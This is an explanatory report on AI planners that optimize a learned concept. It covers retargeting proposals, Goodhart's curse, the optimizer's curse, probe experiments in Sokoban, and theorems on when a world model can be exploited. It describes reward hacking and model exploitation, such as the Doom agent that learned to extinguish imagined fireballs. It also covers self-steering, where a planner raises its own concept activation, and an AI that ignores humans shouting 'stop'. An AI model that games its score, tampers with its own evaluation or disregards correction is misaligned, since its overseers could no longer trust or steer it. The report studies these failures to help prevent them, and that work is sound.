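# Three ways a planner can go wrong when it optimizes its own concept

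## The planner, its world model and the concept it is pointed at

Some AI systems decide what to do by planning. They generate possible plans, predict the result of each, and carry out the one whose predicted result scores best. Usually a programmer defines the score, such as the chance of winning a chess game or the minutes a delivery robot saves. Several proposals in AI safety research would instead base the score on a concept the system has learned. A network that has learned a great deal about the world has probably learned something like an idea of a diamond, or of what its user wants, and the planner could look for plans whose predicted results match that idea as strongly as possible. But a plan can match strongly and still end badly. The system may have mispredicted what the plan would do. Its idea of a diamond may include things that aren't diamonds. Or it may have found a way to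 activate the idea directly, without any diamonds being present.

### One decision, followed through

In a system whose job is to obtain diamonds, the *planner* is the part that generates candidate plans, compares them by a score and picks one. It might generate two plans, buying from a dealer in town and digging in a dry riverbed. The *world model*, which is learned, predicts what would happen if the system carried out each plan. It might predict that buying would leave a smaller bank balance and a pouch of stones on the counter, and that digging would take a week of work and produce a bucket of gravel. Each prediction then goes to the *concept*, a learned internal representation that responds more or less strongly to a described situation. The "diamond" concept responds strongly to the pouch and hardly at all to the gravel. The strength of that response is the plan's *concept score*, and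 the system carries out the plan with the highest score.

If M(p) is the outcome that the world model predicts for plan p, and C(M(p)) is the concept's response to that prediction, the planner picks the p that maximizes C(M(p)). The designers wanted this score to measure real diamonds in the safe (the *intended value*), but the planner has access only to the prediction and the concept's response to it.

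In this report, "world model" means only a predictor of consequences. People use the term for many things, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among them. The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) explains that a world model lets a system act on things that are far away or haven't happened yet, instead of only reacting to what is right in front of its sensors.

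### What a concept looks like inside a network

A neural network's state at any moment is a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have often found that a feature of the situation corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the network represents the feature.

Researchers usually find such a direction with a linear probe. They run the network on many inputs with known labels, record the activations, and fit a very simple classifier that predicts the label from them. The classifier amounts to a vector w, and its dot product with the activations g, written w·g, measures how strongly the feature is present. Researchers can also add w to g, and if the network uses that direction, it then behaves as though the feature were present.

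A direction of this kind reflects how the network learned to respond to examples, and doesn't define what a diamond is. Nothing guarantees that the network will respond sensibly to situations unlike any of those examples. It's also far from obvious that a concept as broad as "human flourishing" corresponds to a single direction, though the proposals below don't strictly need it to.

### Two proposals to aim a planner at a concept

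John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, called his version "Just Retarget the Search". He complained that other people's alignment schemes tend to be elaborate, and that their inventors tend to add that everything would work better with great interpretability tools, which are tools for studying what goes on inside networks. He argued that with tools that good, designers could skip the schemes. They would find the AI's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, and the internal process by which it searches for plans. They would then rewire the search, or set its input, so that it looks for plans that satisfy the concept. This is called *retargeting*.

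Wentworth makes two assumptions. The first is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds that learn from the same world end up with much the same concepts. If that holds, the AI will have a usable concept of human values, or of the user's intention, or of corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction). The second is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the system, which takes a goal as input and would work just as well with a different one. His follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), compares this to a path-finding algorithm, which accepts any start and end point on a map. Such a search can also call itself on smaller problems. For example, to get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it first looks for a way to Sacramento or San Francisco.

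Wentworth acknowledges several weaknesses. Engineers may have to compose the target in the AI's own conceptual language rather than find it ready-made among the AI's concepts, and he guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express that way than "human values". They would probably have to redo the retargeting throughout training, before a half-formed search settles on some other goal. The target could stop working if the AI's picture of the world changes a lot. He doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target would be fatal there. He likes the method because it removes one of the two classic problems, whether training gave the system the intended goal. Engineers set the goal by hand, so they only have to choose the right one. He still held to the plan at the end of 2025, when he restated it in *The Plan* (2025).

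Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, described a similar setup in 2023. He imagines a future AI that learns somewhat like the human brain, with one part that produces thoughts, including plans, and another that assigns each thought a value. An AI that has read and watched enough human material will have learned the concept "human flourishing". The engineers then assign a very high value to the activations that go with this concept, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero. From then on, the AI judges its plans by how strongly they activate the concept. Byrnes compares it to a teenager who hears their idol call the moon the best thing ever and from then on likes anything that involves the moon.

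He calls the plan mediocre and says he can't tell whether it would lead to a good future. One practical problem he raises is that an AI that puts no value on charging its battery may not charge it. Useful habits would therefore have to regain some value of their own, and they might then compete with human flourishing. A more fundamental problem is that the engineers may pick out the wrong concept. If they look for activations that appear when somebody in a video says "human flourishing", they may have found the concept of a person saying those words.

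### Do trained systems contain a search that anyone could retarget?

In Byrnes's design, the programmers build the part that evaluates plans, so they know where it is. Wentworth's proposal requires training to produce a search on its own. In the comments under his post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that it would, because he thought this was a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. Search also takes more computation than rules of thumb. A model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't look through 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, in which case most of the narrowing down happens when those plans are generated, and changing the goal used to choose among them may have little effect.

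Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be picturing brute-force search. Good search algorithms also use rules of thumb, which they can generate automatically by simplifying the problem. For example, if the walls of a maze are ignored, the straight-line distance to the exit becomes a guide to which way to go. This rule is specific to mazes but works for any exit. Wentworth also noted that people can take on arbitrary jobs and work out how to do them. Shah partly agreed. If a system did have a search that it used for all its subproblems, he saw no strong reason why retargeting the outermost call should fail. But he still expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to what they were trained on, with search playing a minor role.

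Another commenter's example seems to show the difficulty better than the maze does. The chess program Stockfish combines search with a lot of specialised knowledge about winning. If it were told to end up with as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but most of the knowledge that made it fast and strong would be useless. So a system might be retargetable in principle and still rather bad at its new goal. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* would avoid the dispute by keeping only the AI's world model, finding the target concept in it, and writing or training a new planner on top.

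### What experiments and proofs have established

The best direct evidence of search inside a trained network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The network had no built-in world model or planning procedure. It has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

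The researchers guessed that two concepts would be useful to a planner: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each concept has the value up, down, left, right or never. They trained linear probes to read these values from the 32 numbers at each square, and the probes did far better than ones that saw only the board. When the readings are drawn as arrows, they form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow from both ends, and the agent sometimes drops one that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the arrows predicted its later actions better.

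All of this evidence could still be a by-product of some other process, so they also altered the plans. They made levels with a short route and a long route to the finish, where the agent takes the short one without intervention. They then added probe vectors to its activations, using the "never" vector on squares along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels of each type (25 layouts, each in eight rotations and reflections) and compared the results with those from random vectors of similar size.

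| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in some cases, and their results varied widely from one set to the next, but the gap is still hard to dismiss. This network makes plans that outsiders can read and rewrite, which counts against the strongest form of Shah's doubt. It is much weaker evidence about retargeting, because the interventions changed the agent's route but not its goal. The agent still put boxes on targets, as the success criterion required. Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

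*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an outsider can recover this model from the agent's choices alone. Agents that optimize only for the next step are an exception. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes that assumption.

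### Goodhart's law, and three bad plans

Goodhart's law is the standard reason to stay worried even after engineers have connected a capable search to a concept that looks like the right one. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in the economy tend to break down once policymakers rely on them. More generally, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimizes the measure. For example, exam results are a decent guide to what pupils know until schools start drilling for the exam.

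The concept score is such a measure. Ordinary plans that score high on "diamond" probably do bring in diamonds. But the planner picks the highest-scoring plan, and a plan can score highest because it is good or because it is overrated. *Selection pressure* is how strongly a search favours high scores. A planner that compares ten million plans applies much more of it than one that compares ten, and has far more chances to find an overrated plan.

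Three plans could each top the diamond planner's ranking and yield no diamonds. The first is to dig under a certain hill, where the world model predicts a rich deposit but there is only clay. In this case, called *misprediction*, the concept responds correctly to the predicted diamonds, but the prediction is false.

Or the planner might set up a workshop that makes stones that only look like diamonds. The world model predicts the result perfectly, including what the stones are made of, but the "diamond" concept responds to them as it would to real diamonds. This error is *misclassification*, and a better forecast would not prevent it.

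The remaining plan, *self-steering*, needs no stones, real or fake. The system changes its own internal state so that the "diamond" activation runs high, much as the Sokoban researchers raised activations from outside without changing the board. Byrnes expects an AI of his design to reject such a plan because it would judge the plan by the concept it has now, but this may not hold for other designs.

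## How one inflated score divides into three errors

All three of these diamond plans score too high, and some algebra shows how much of the excess comes from each error. The algebra needs more notation than C(M(p)) because that formula treats the concept as a fixed function, whereas in self-steering the concept's activation changes for reasons unrelated to the predicted outcome.

For a plan a, M(a) is again the predicted outcome, and T(a) is the outcome the plan would really have. Lower-case c is the concept as it stood before planning began. Engineers could save a copy of it, and c(M(a)) is that copy's response to the prediction. The planner ranks plans by y(a), the activation the concept actually reaches in the running system. V is the intended value, so V(T(a)) is what the real outcome is worth to the designers.

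The total excess is y(a) − V(T(a)). Subtracting c(M(a)) and adding it back changes nothing, and neither does doing the same with c(T(a)), so:

y(a) − V(T(a)) = [y(a) − c(M(a))] + [c(M(a)) − c(T(a))] + [c(T(a)) − V(T(a))]

The brackets are self-steering, misprediction and misclassification, in that order. Self-steering is the gap between the activation reached and the response that the unaltered concept gives to the same prediction. Misprediction is how much the unaltered concept's response depends on seeing the predicted outcome instead of the real one. Misclassification is the excess that remains when the unaltered concept has an accurate description of what happens. On a scale from 0 to 10, the three plans might look like this:

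| Plan | y(a) | c(M(a)) | c(T(a)) | V(T(a)) | Where the excess arises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dig under the hill | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | Misprediction |
| Make look-alike stones | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | Misclassification |
| Raise the activation directly | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Self-steering |

The equation is true by construction, so it can't be evidence that any AI system makes these errors. It also requires c and V to be on the same scale, which in practice means calibrating the concept on ordinary plans whose worth the designers can judge. Any of the bracketed terms can be negative. For example, a concept that doesn't respond to laboratory-grown diamonds underrates a plan to grow some, which could partly hide an overoptimistic forecast.

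### Why the top-scoring plan is usually overrated

Even if scores are too low as often as they are too high, the errors don't average out for the plan with the highest score, as they would for a plan picked at random. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved this in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one that looks best. People who follow these recommendations should expect the chosen option to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average.

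In the simplest example in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, three options are all worth zero, and their estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. That average rises to 1.54 with ten options and to about 2 with thirty.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short general proof. The top-scoring option can't be worth more than the truly best option, and its score can't be lower. So its score exceeds its value by at least as much as the truly best option's score exceeds that option's value. The second difference is zero on average, because which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates.

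The expected disappointment is largest when the options have equal true values. It shrinks as the true values spread out, but more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in the original simulation, which raises the expected disappointment for three options worth −1, 0 and 1 from 0.22 to 0.54.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, combined this result with Goodhart's law and called it "Goodhart's Curse". Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online alignment reference, explains that a powerful AI that maximizes a stand-in for human values will tend to reach outcomes whose value the stand-in overstates. This can happen even if the AI has no wish to cheat and doesn't list its options one by one, since a search that keeps making small improvements to a single plan also drifts towards overrated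 plans.

The curse gets worse when some scores are much noisier than others. In Arbital's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five would lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. One of the losing actions gets the highest estimate about nine times in ten. For a planner with a learned concept, the noisiest scores probably belong to the plans least like anything in its training.

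### The best of a thousand plans

Suppose the planner compares 1,000 plans whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Misprediction and misclassification each add a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5, independent of the value and of each other. There is no self-steering yet. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 1² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.225. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.225, or about 3.97.

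When the true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed, each one's expected share of the winning score equals its share of the variance. Of the 3.97, true value contributes 2.65 (two thirds) and each error contributes 0.66 (one sixth).

| Search | Winning score | True value | Misprediction | Misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.88 | 1.26 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.97 | 2.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
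| Best of 1,000,000 | 5.96 | 3.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Best of 1,000, perfect prediction | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0 | 0.72 |

More selection pressure makes the winning plan better as well as more overrated, so a planner like this would be well worth running even though its plans would keep disappointing its designers.

The bottom row of the table shows what happens if engineers perfect the world model and leave the concept unchanged. The winning plan's value rises from 2.65 to 2.90, but the misclassification in it also rises, from 0.66 to 0.72. Misclassification now accounts for a fifth of the variance instead of a sixth, so the search selects for it more strongly. Engineers could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the concept had become worse.

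Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with prior beliefs about how good the options tend to be. In this example, that means multiplying every score by two thirds. The winner's 3.97 becomes 2.65, and the disappointment disappears. But the same plan still wins, because every score shrinks by the same proportion. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, and then the planner has to know which ones. Arbital warns that a wide search would also find any large flaws in that knowledge.

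### When self-steering changes the choice

Now suppose the "diamond" activation is 2 points too high for every plan the system considers. The winning score rises from 3.97 to 5.97. The self-steering is large, but it does no harm because the ranking stays the same and the planner picks the same plan as before, still worth 2.65 on average.

Smith and Winkler discuss a similar effect in ordinary estimates. If an oil company compares several ways to develop a field, all the estimates may depend on the same guess about how much oil is there, so a bad guess shifts them all together. In a simple case, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the company then picks an overrated option. If the errors always match, the company picks an overrated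 option only half the time, and its average disappointment is zero.

A shared lift is no longer harmless when the planner uses the score for more than ranking plans. For example, a planner that stops searching once a score passes 5 would accept plans it used to reject. A planner that trades "diamond" off against "expense" would spend too much on diamonds. And if the activation has a ceiling, the lift could push many plans up to it, leaving the planner unable to tell them apart.

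The ranking changes when the lift is bigger for some plans than for others. If the lift behaved like one more independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner's value would fall from 2.65 to 2.45. In a more extreme case, a planner that can set its own activation might find one plan with a lift of 20, and that plan would win whatever it did in the outside world. This can only happen if the planner ranks plans by the activation they would produce rather than by the unaltered concept's response to the prediction.

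### Errors with heavy tails

A lift of 20 would be extremely unlikely under a bell curve, and the thousand-plan example looks benign partly because it rules out errors that large. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that normal distributions fall off so fast that fewer than 1% of the values above 4 standard deviations are also above 5. An extremely high score therefore most likely combines a good deal of value with a fair amount of error, because a value or an error large enough to produce that score alone would be extraordinarily rare.

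Suppose each of the 1,000 plans also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a glitch that adds 20 points to its score. There is a 63% chance that at least one plan gets the extra points, and a plan that gets them nearly always wins. If there is only one such plan, its true value is 0 on average, like any other plan's. A much larger search would solve this. Among a million plans there would be about a thousand glitches, all the same size, and the planner would pick the highest-scoring of those plans, again worth about 2.65.

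This does not happen when errors are *heavy-tailed*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so a larger search keeps finding larger errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as true value plus an independent error, and calculates the average value of all options that score above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the value, this average falls back to the average of all the options as the threshold rises, and choosing by score becomes no better than choosing at random. If the error's tail is light enough, as a normal distribution's is, and value has no upper limit, the average value keeps rising.

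They also proved a related result about penalizing a language model during training for drifting from its original behaviour, which is a common safeguard. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with hardly any drift by very rarely producing outputs with enormous scores.

To see whether real errors look like this, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's answers. They looked at the scores of tens of thousands of texts and ran an automated search for strange strings with high scores. Most of the evidence suggested that the scores had light tails, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about two fairly small models of that time, but it's weaker evidence about errors, because the researchers could only measure the whole score and their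 search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

Light tails aren't enough if the errors depend on the value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Plans within one standard deviation of the average get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans get no error. At every level of value, the error averages zero and has a light tail. Yet nearly all the highest scores belong to middling plans, because only those plans can have errors. The average value of the top-scoring plans tends to 1, not to zero as the paper says, because a slightly better plan needs a slightly smaller error to reach the top. Either way, comparing more plans eventually stops helping. The researchers think some dependence between error and value explains why language models in earlier experiments got worse when trained too hard against a reward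 model.

Misclassification is often a consistent blind spot, which is even less like random noise. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth studies scores that omit some of what matters, using a model with no uncertainty about outcomes. In one example, true value is happiness plus beauty, resources are limited, and the score counts only happiness. Starting from 3 units of each, maximizing the score leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, so total value falls from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from 2 units of each leads to the same result, but total value rises slightly, from 4. A planner with a perfect world model can therefore do real damage through its concept alone, though the amount depends on how much value there was at the start.

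### Tracing a failure to its error

When a plan has gone wrong, engineers can work through the equation with the saved copy of the concept. They first give the copy the prediction that the planner used. If it responds much less strongly than the running system did, the difference is self-steering. Then they give it an accurate account of what happened, in the same form as the world model's predictions. If the response drops sharply, as it should for a hole full of clay, the world model was wrong. If the copy still responds strongly to an outcome that the designers reject, the concept is wrong.

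Engineers need to copy the concept before the system starts planning. A system that has tampered with its own "diamond" concept might respond to clay as it would to diamonds, and engineers who tested only the altered concept would mistake this for misclassification.

Saving the direction w that a probe finds for the concept isn't enough either, because the system could still raise w·g by changing the activations g. The engineers also need a snapshot of everything that turns a description of an outcome into activations.

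The last step requires them to judge the real outcome for themselves. A jeweller can test whether a stone is a diamond, but nobody has an equally good test for human flourishing.

### Where the errors run together

Suppose the world model describes stones by their colour, hardness and sparkle, but has no variable for what they are made of. The workshop's look-alikes then match real diamonds in every respect the model can represent, so an accurate account of them, translated into the model's terms, is identical to an account of real diamonds. The equation therefore assigns the whole excess to misclassification. Changing the concept alone could not fix this, because it gets the same input for look-alikes and real diamonds. Engineers would have to add the missing variable to the world model and then train the concept to use it.

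Two errors can also occur together. Suppose the planner buys stones from a dealer and expects real diamonds, but the dealer delivers fakes and the concept can't tell the difference. The saved copy responds as strongly to the fakes as to the predicted diamonds, so the test assigns the whole error to the concept, although the forecast was also false. If the equation used V(M(a)), the worth of the predicted outcome, in place of c(T(a)), it would assign the whole error to the forecast. Both need fixing, because the concept would still score fakes as highly as diamonds if only the forecast improved, and the planner would still expect real diamonds if only the concept did.

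Bad luck can look like misprediction. A dig correctly forecast to have a 90% chance of finding diamonds still fails one time in ten. Engineers would have to compare predictions with results over many plans to tell the two apart.

The boundary of self-steering is also blurry. Suppose a system plans to cover the walls with pictures of diamonds. If the concept responds strongly to the prediction of a room full of pictures, the error is misclassification. If it responds only later, when the system's camera sees the walls, then y(a) is high and c(M(a)) is low. The equation therefore classifies the error as self-steering, even though the system never tampered with its own internals.

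### Earlier versions of the distinction

Arbital draws part of this distinction. It separates the target that designers formally give an AI, the AI's current estimate of that target, and what people really value. As the AI learns more, its estimate gets closer to the target, but the gap between the target and people's real values remains. That remaining gap closely resembles misclassification. For example, designers might define human values in terms of the human brain, and the AI might later scan a brain and conclude that the definition calls for giving everybody heroin. It would then ignore people who shouted "stop", because it would learn nothing new about its target from their protests. The gap between estimate and target isn't quite misprediction, though, since it concerns what the target is and not what a plan would do.

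A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* imagined an optimizer that learns an approximation of its score and maximizes that, which creates a gap between the approximation and the score in addition to the one between the score and the goal. The post is about the "regressional" kind of Goodhart effect, in which selecting high scores also selects noise. The term comes from a taxonomy by the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, which sorts Goodhart effects by how the score and the goal diverge. The noise can come from either a forecast or a concept, so the regressional kind doesn't correspond to just one of the three errors.

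Byrnes came closer in the comments under his 2023 plan, which *My AGI safety research* (2025), his end-of-year review, still lists as one of his two "sketchy" plans for alignment. He distinguished three failures:

- The engineers attach value to the wrong concept.
- The AI acts on its short-term preferences, and the result is bad by its long-term ones.
- The AI has long-term preferences, but ignorance or confusion leads it to decisions that don't satisfy them.

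The last of these is roughly misprediction. Choosing the wrong concept can cause misclassification, but a well-chosen concept can also misclassify unfamiliar outcomes, which Byrnes doesn't list. The conflict between short-term and long-term preferences has no counterpart in the equation, which assumes a single score. Self-steering isn't on the list because Byrnes dealt with it separately.

The commenter he was answering doubted that the three failures could be kept apart. Suppose somebody buys a burrito from a dubious stand, enjoys it, and spends the next four hours in the bathroom. This could be a conflict between short-term and long-term preferences, a decision that failed to satisfy those preferences, or a case of valuing the wrong thing. The test with an accurate account fairly clearly identifies the mistake as misprediction, because most people would have walked past the stand if they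 had known about the four hours in advance.

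## When the world model mispredicts what a plan will do

A world model can be accurate nearly everywhere and still ruin a planner's choices, because search tends to lead to the places where the model is wrong.

### How a search reaches the model's mistakes

Suppose engineers train the diamond planner's world model on records of past digs, nearly all of them in riverbeds. The model learns to predict well how many diamonds a riverbed dig will yield. For a kind of hill that nobody has dug, it has to extrapolate, and it could predict far too many diamonds or far too few.

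Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* that engineers usually train world models on recorded behaviour, often an expert's. A planner chooses actions only because they improve the predicted result, whether or not they resemble that behaviour, so its search often moves into situations the model has rarely or never seen. The plans it finds there can act as *adversarial inputs*, which are inputs that cause a learned model to make large errors and that people often find by searching for them.

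Errors also build up over the length of a plan. A typical world model predicts one step, then uses that prediction to predict the next. If each step has a 1% chance of a serious error that nothing later corrects, a 25-step forecast has a 78% chance of avoiding such errors, and a 100-step forecast only 37%. The odds may be worse in practice, because an early error can lead the forecast into situations even less like the training data, where the error rate is higher than 1%.

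The optimizer's curse then applies to these forecasts. If the forecast for a hill is too low, the planner digs somewhere else and usually just misses an opportunity. If the forecast is too high, the hill moves up the ranking, so the planner is more likely to dig there.

### The agent that put out imaginary fireballs

In the best-known early example, *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent on a scenario from the shooting game Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the agent has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

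Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the agent acted at random. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second, the world model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a tiny controller entirely in the world model's simulation of the game. An evolutionary algorithm tried many controllers and repeatedly adjusted them to increase predicted survival time.

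This agent chooses its actions with a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in each situation, rather than by comparing plans. But its training compared policies by their predicted results, much as a planner compares plans, and the same problem arose. In early experiments the agent learned two tricks that don't work in the real game. In some games it moved in a way that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all, and when a fireball did begin to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving in a certain way.

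The world model predicted a range of possible futures, and a setting called temperature controlled how random the sampling from them was. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each agent in 100 real games. The ± figures show how widely the scores varied.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
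| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1893 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1864 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, slightly better than the agents that scored nearly perfectly in the model. The gap between the agents' scores in the model and in the real game comes from misprediction, because both columns count survival time in the same way and neither involves a learned concept.

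The extinguished fireballs are better evidence of a search finding a flaw than the largest gaps are, because the agent had to find the movements that extinguished them. At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so nearly any controller would have scored well and the training had little to select for.

Raising the temperature made such tricks less reliable. At 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the agent did better in the real one. At 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the agent learned less, although its results also varied less. The fix was simple, but finding the best temperature required testing agents in the real game, which is impossible for a plan that can be tried only once.

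*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, reports the same scores. It also notes that the controller could see the world model's hidden state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

Researchers call this problem *model exploitation*, but for years the term had no agreed formal definition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, proposes one based on rankings. The value J of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A world model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

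J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

In other words, π is better in reality but π′ looks better in the model. For example, buying from the dealer brings in more diamonds than digging under the hill, but the model predicts the opposite. A model that overestimates every policy by the same amount is inaccurate but not exploitable, because the error doesn't change their ranking.

The definition copies the one Skalse and colleagues gave for *reward hacking* in 2022. They kept the world fixed and compared two reward functions (rules for scoring what happens), such as what the designers want and a stand-in for it. The pair is hackable if some policy π scores higher than another policy π′ under the first reward function but lower under the second.

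### What the theorems rule out

A wrong model might still be safe if its errors only blurred distinctions. It could rate two unequal policies as equal, for instance, without ever putting the worse one ahead. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the set of policies is rich enough. The set has to include some policy along with all slight variations on it, such as turning left 51% of the time instead of 50%. The model then has to do one of three things: rank all the policies exactly as reality does, rate them all the same, or reverse at least one pair. (The theorem assumes that the policies aren't all equally good in reality.)

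The proof uses small changes to a policy. At any policy, one direction of change improves its real value fastest, and one improves its predicted value fastest. If these directions differ, some small change makes the policy better in reality and worse in the model, or the reverse, so the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the two rankings are identical.

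Restricting the planner to good policies doesn't help, because the result also holds for the set of all policies whose value is within some fixed distance of the best. It also holds for policies that are nearly but not completely deterministic.

But the theorem doesn't show how much real value a reversal loses. If two policies are both within 0.01 of the best real value, swapping them loses at most 0.01. The theorem also doesn't show that the planner would choose either policy in the reversed pair. A model could rank two terrible policies in the wrong order and still put the best policy first. The theorem covers only worlds with finitely many situations and actions.

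The theorem does not cover a planner that compares a fixed list of a thousand plans. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved that if the list of policies is finite, designers can always find a stand-in reward that ranks the policies somewhat differently from the true reward but reverses no pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a minor condition missing from the original proof, then show that world models have no such guarantee.

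Their counterexample is milder than this sounds. It has two situations and two actions, and in each situation one of the actions earns a reward. The first policy takes the rewarded action in both situations, the second in neither, and the third in only one. Wherever the actions lead, the first policy ranks highest and the second lowest, so every model ranks all three correctly. That is the only reason no model can rank them differently without reversing a pair, and it also means that no planner would come to harm in this example. Whether some simple condition would make a finite list of policies safe is an open question, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues suspect that none would.

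They also connect the two kinds of failure by showing that whenever a world model reverses the ranking of two policies, some reward function would reverse it in the real world too. They construct this function by rewarding whatever the worse policy does more often than the better one. This link is weaker than it might seem, because flipping the sign of the true reward would also reverse the ranking.

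The converse is false. Suppose the reward depends only on which action the agent takes, and the stand-in rewards the wrong action. The stand-in then reverses the ranking of the actions, which no error in the world model could do, because the reward doesn't depend on where the actions lead. A better world model would not help in such a task.

### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Bhamidipaty and colleagues introduce a tolerance, ε, to separate trivial reversals from serious ones. A model is ε-exploitable only if, for some π and π′, π is better than π′ by more than ε in reality but worse by more than ε in the model.

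They then work out how far ahead a planner can look before such a reversal becomes possible. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.9 corresponds to about ten steps. The model's error, δ, is the largest difference between the probability that the model gives to some result of an action and that result's real probability, over all situations and actions. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, no ε-reversal can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

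H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For example, if a model's probabilities are never off by more than 1% (δ = 0.01) and we ignore reversals worth less than one step's full reward (ε = 1), the square root is √400 = 20. The safe horizon is then (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps.

The proof starts from a known limit, ε, on the error in any policy's value. At horizon h, ε = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ), which here is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1. If one policy's value were more than ε above another's in the model but more than ε below it in reality, the errors in the two values would add up to more than 2ε. At least one of them would then exceed ε, which is impossible.

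The formula can't be improved without further assumptions, as an example with two actions shows. The planner earns 1 per step as long as it stays out of a trap. Action A is actually safe, while action B has a 1% chance of dropping the planner into the trap for good. The model swaps the two actions, so its probabilities are off by only 1%, but the planner always picks B. At an effective horizon of 11, it earns 10 instead of 11. At a horizon of 101, which gives the distant future more weight, the same error halves its earnings from 101 to 50.5.

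The safe horizon depends a lot on what counts as a serious reversal. In the right-hand column below, ε is a tenth of the most the planner could earn over the whole horizon, while in the column beside it ε stays at 1.

| Largest error δ | Safe horizon, ε = 1 | Safe horizon, ε = a tenth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |
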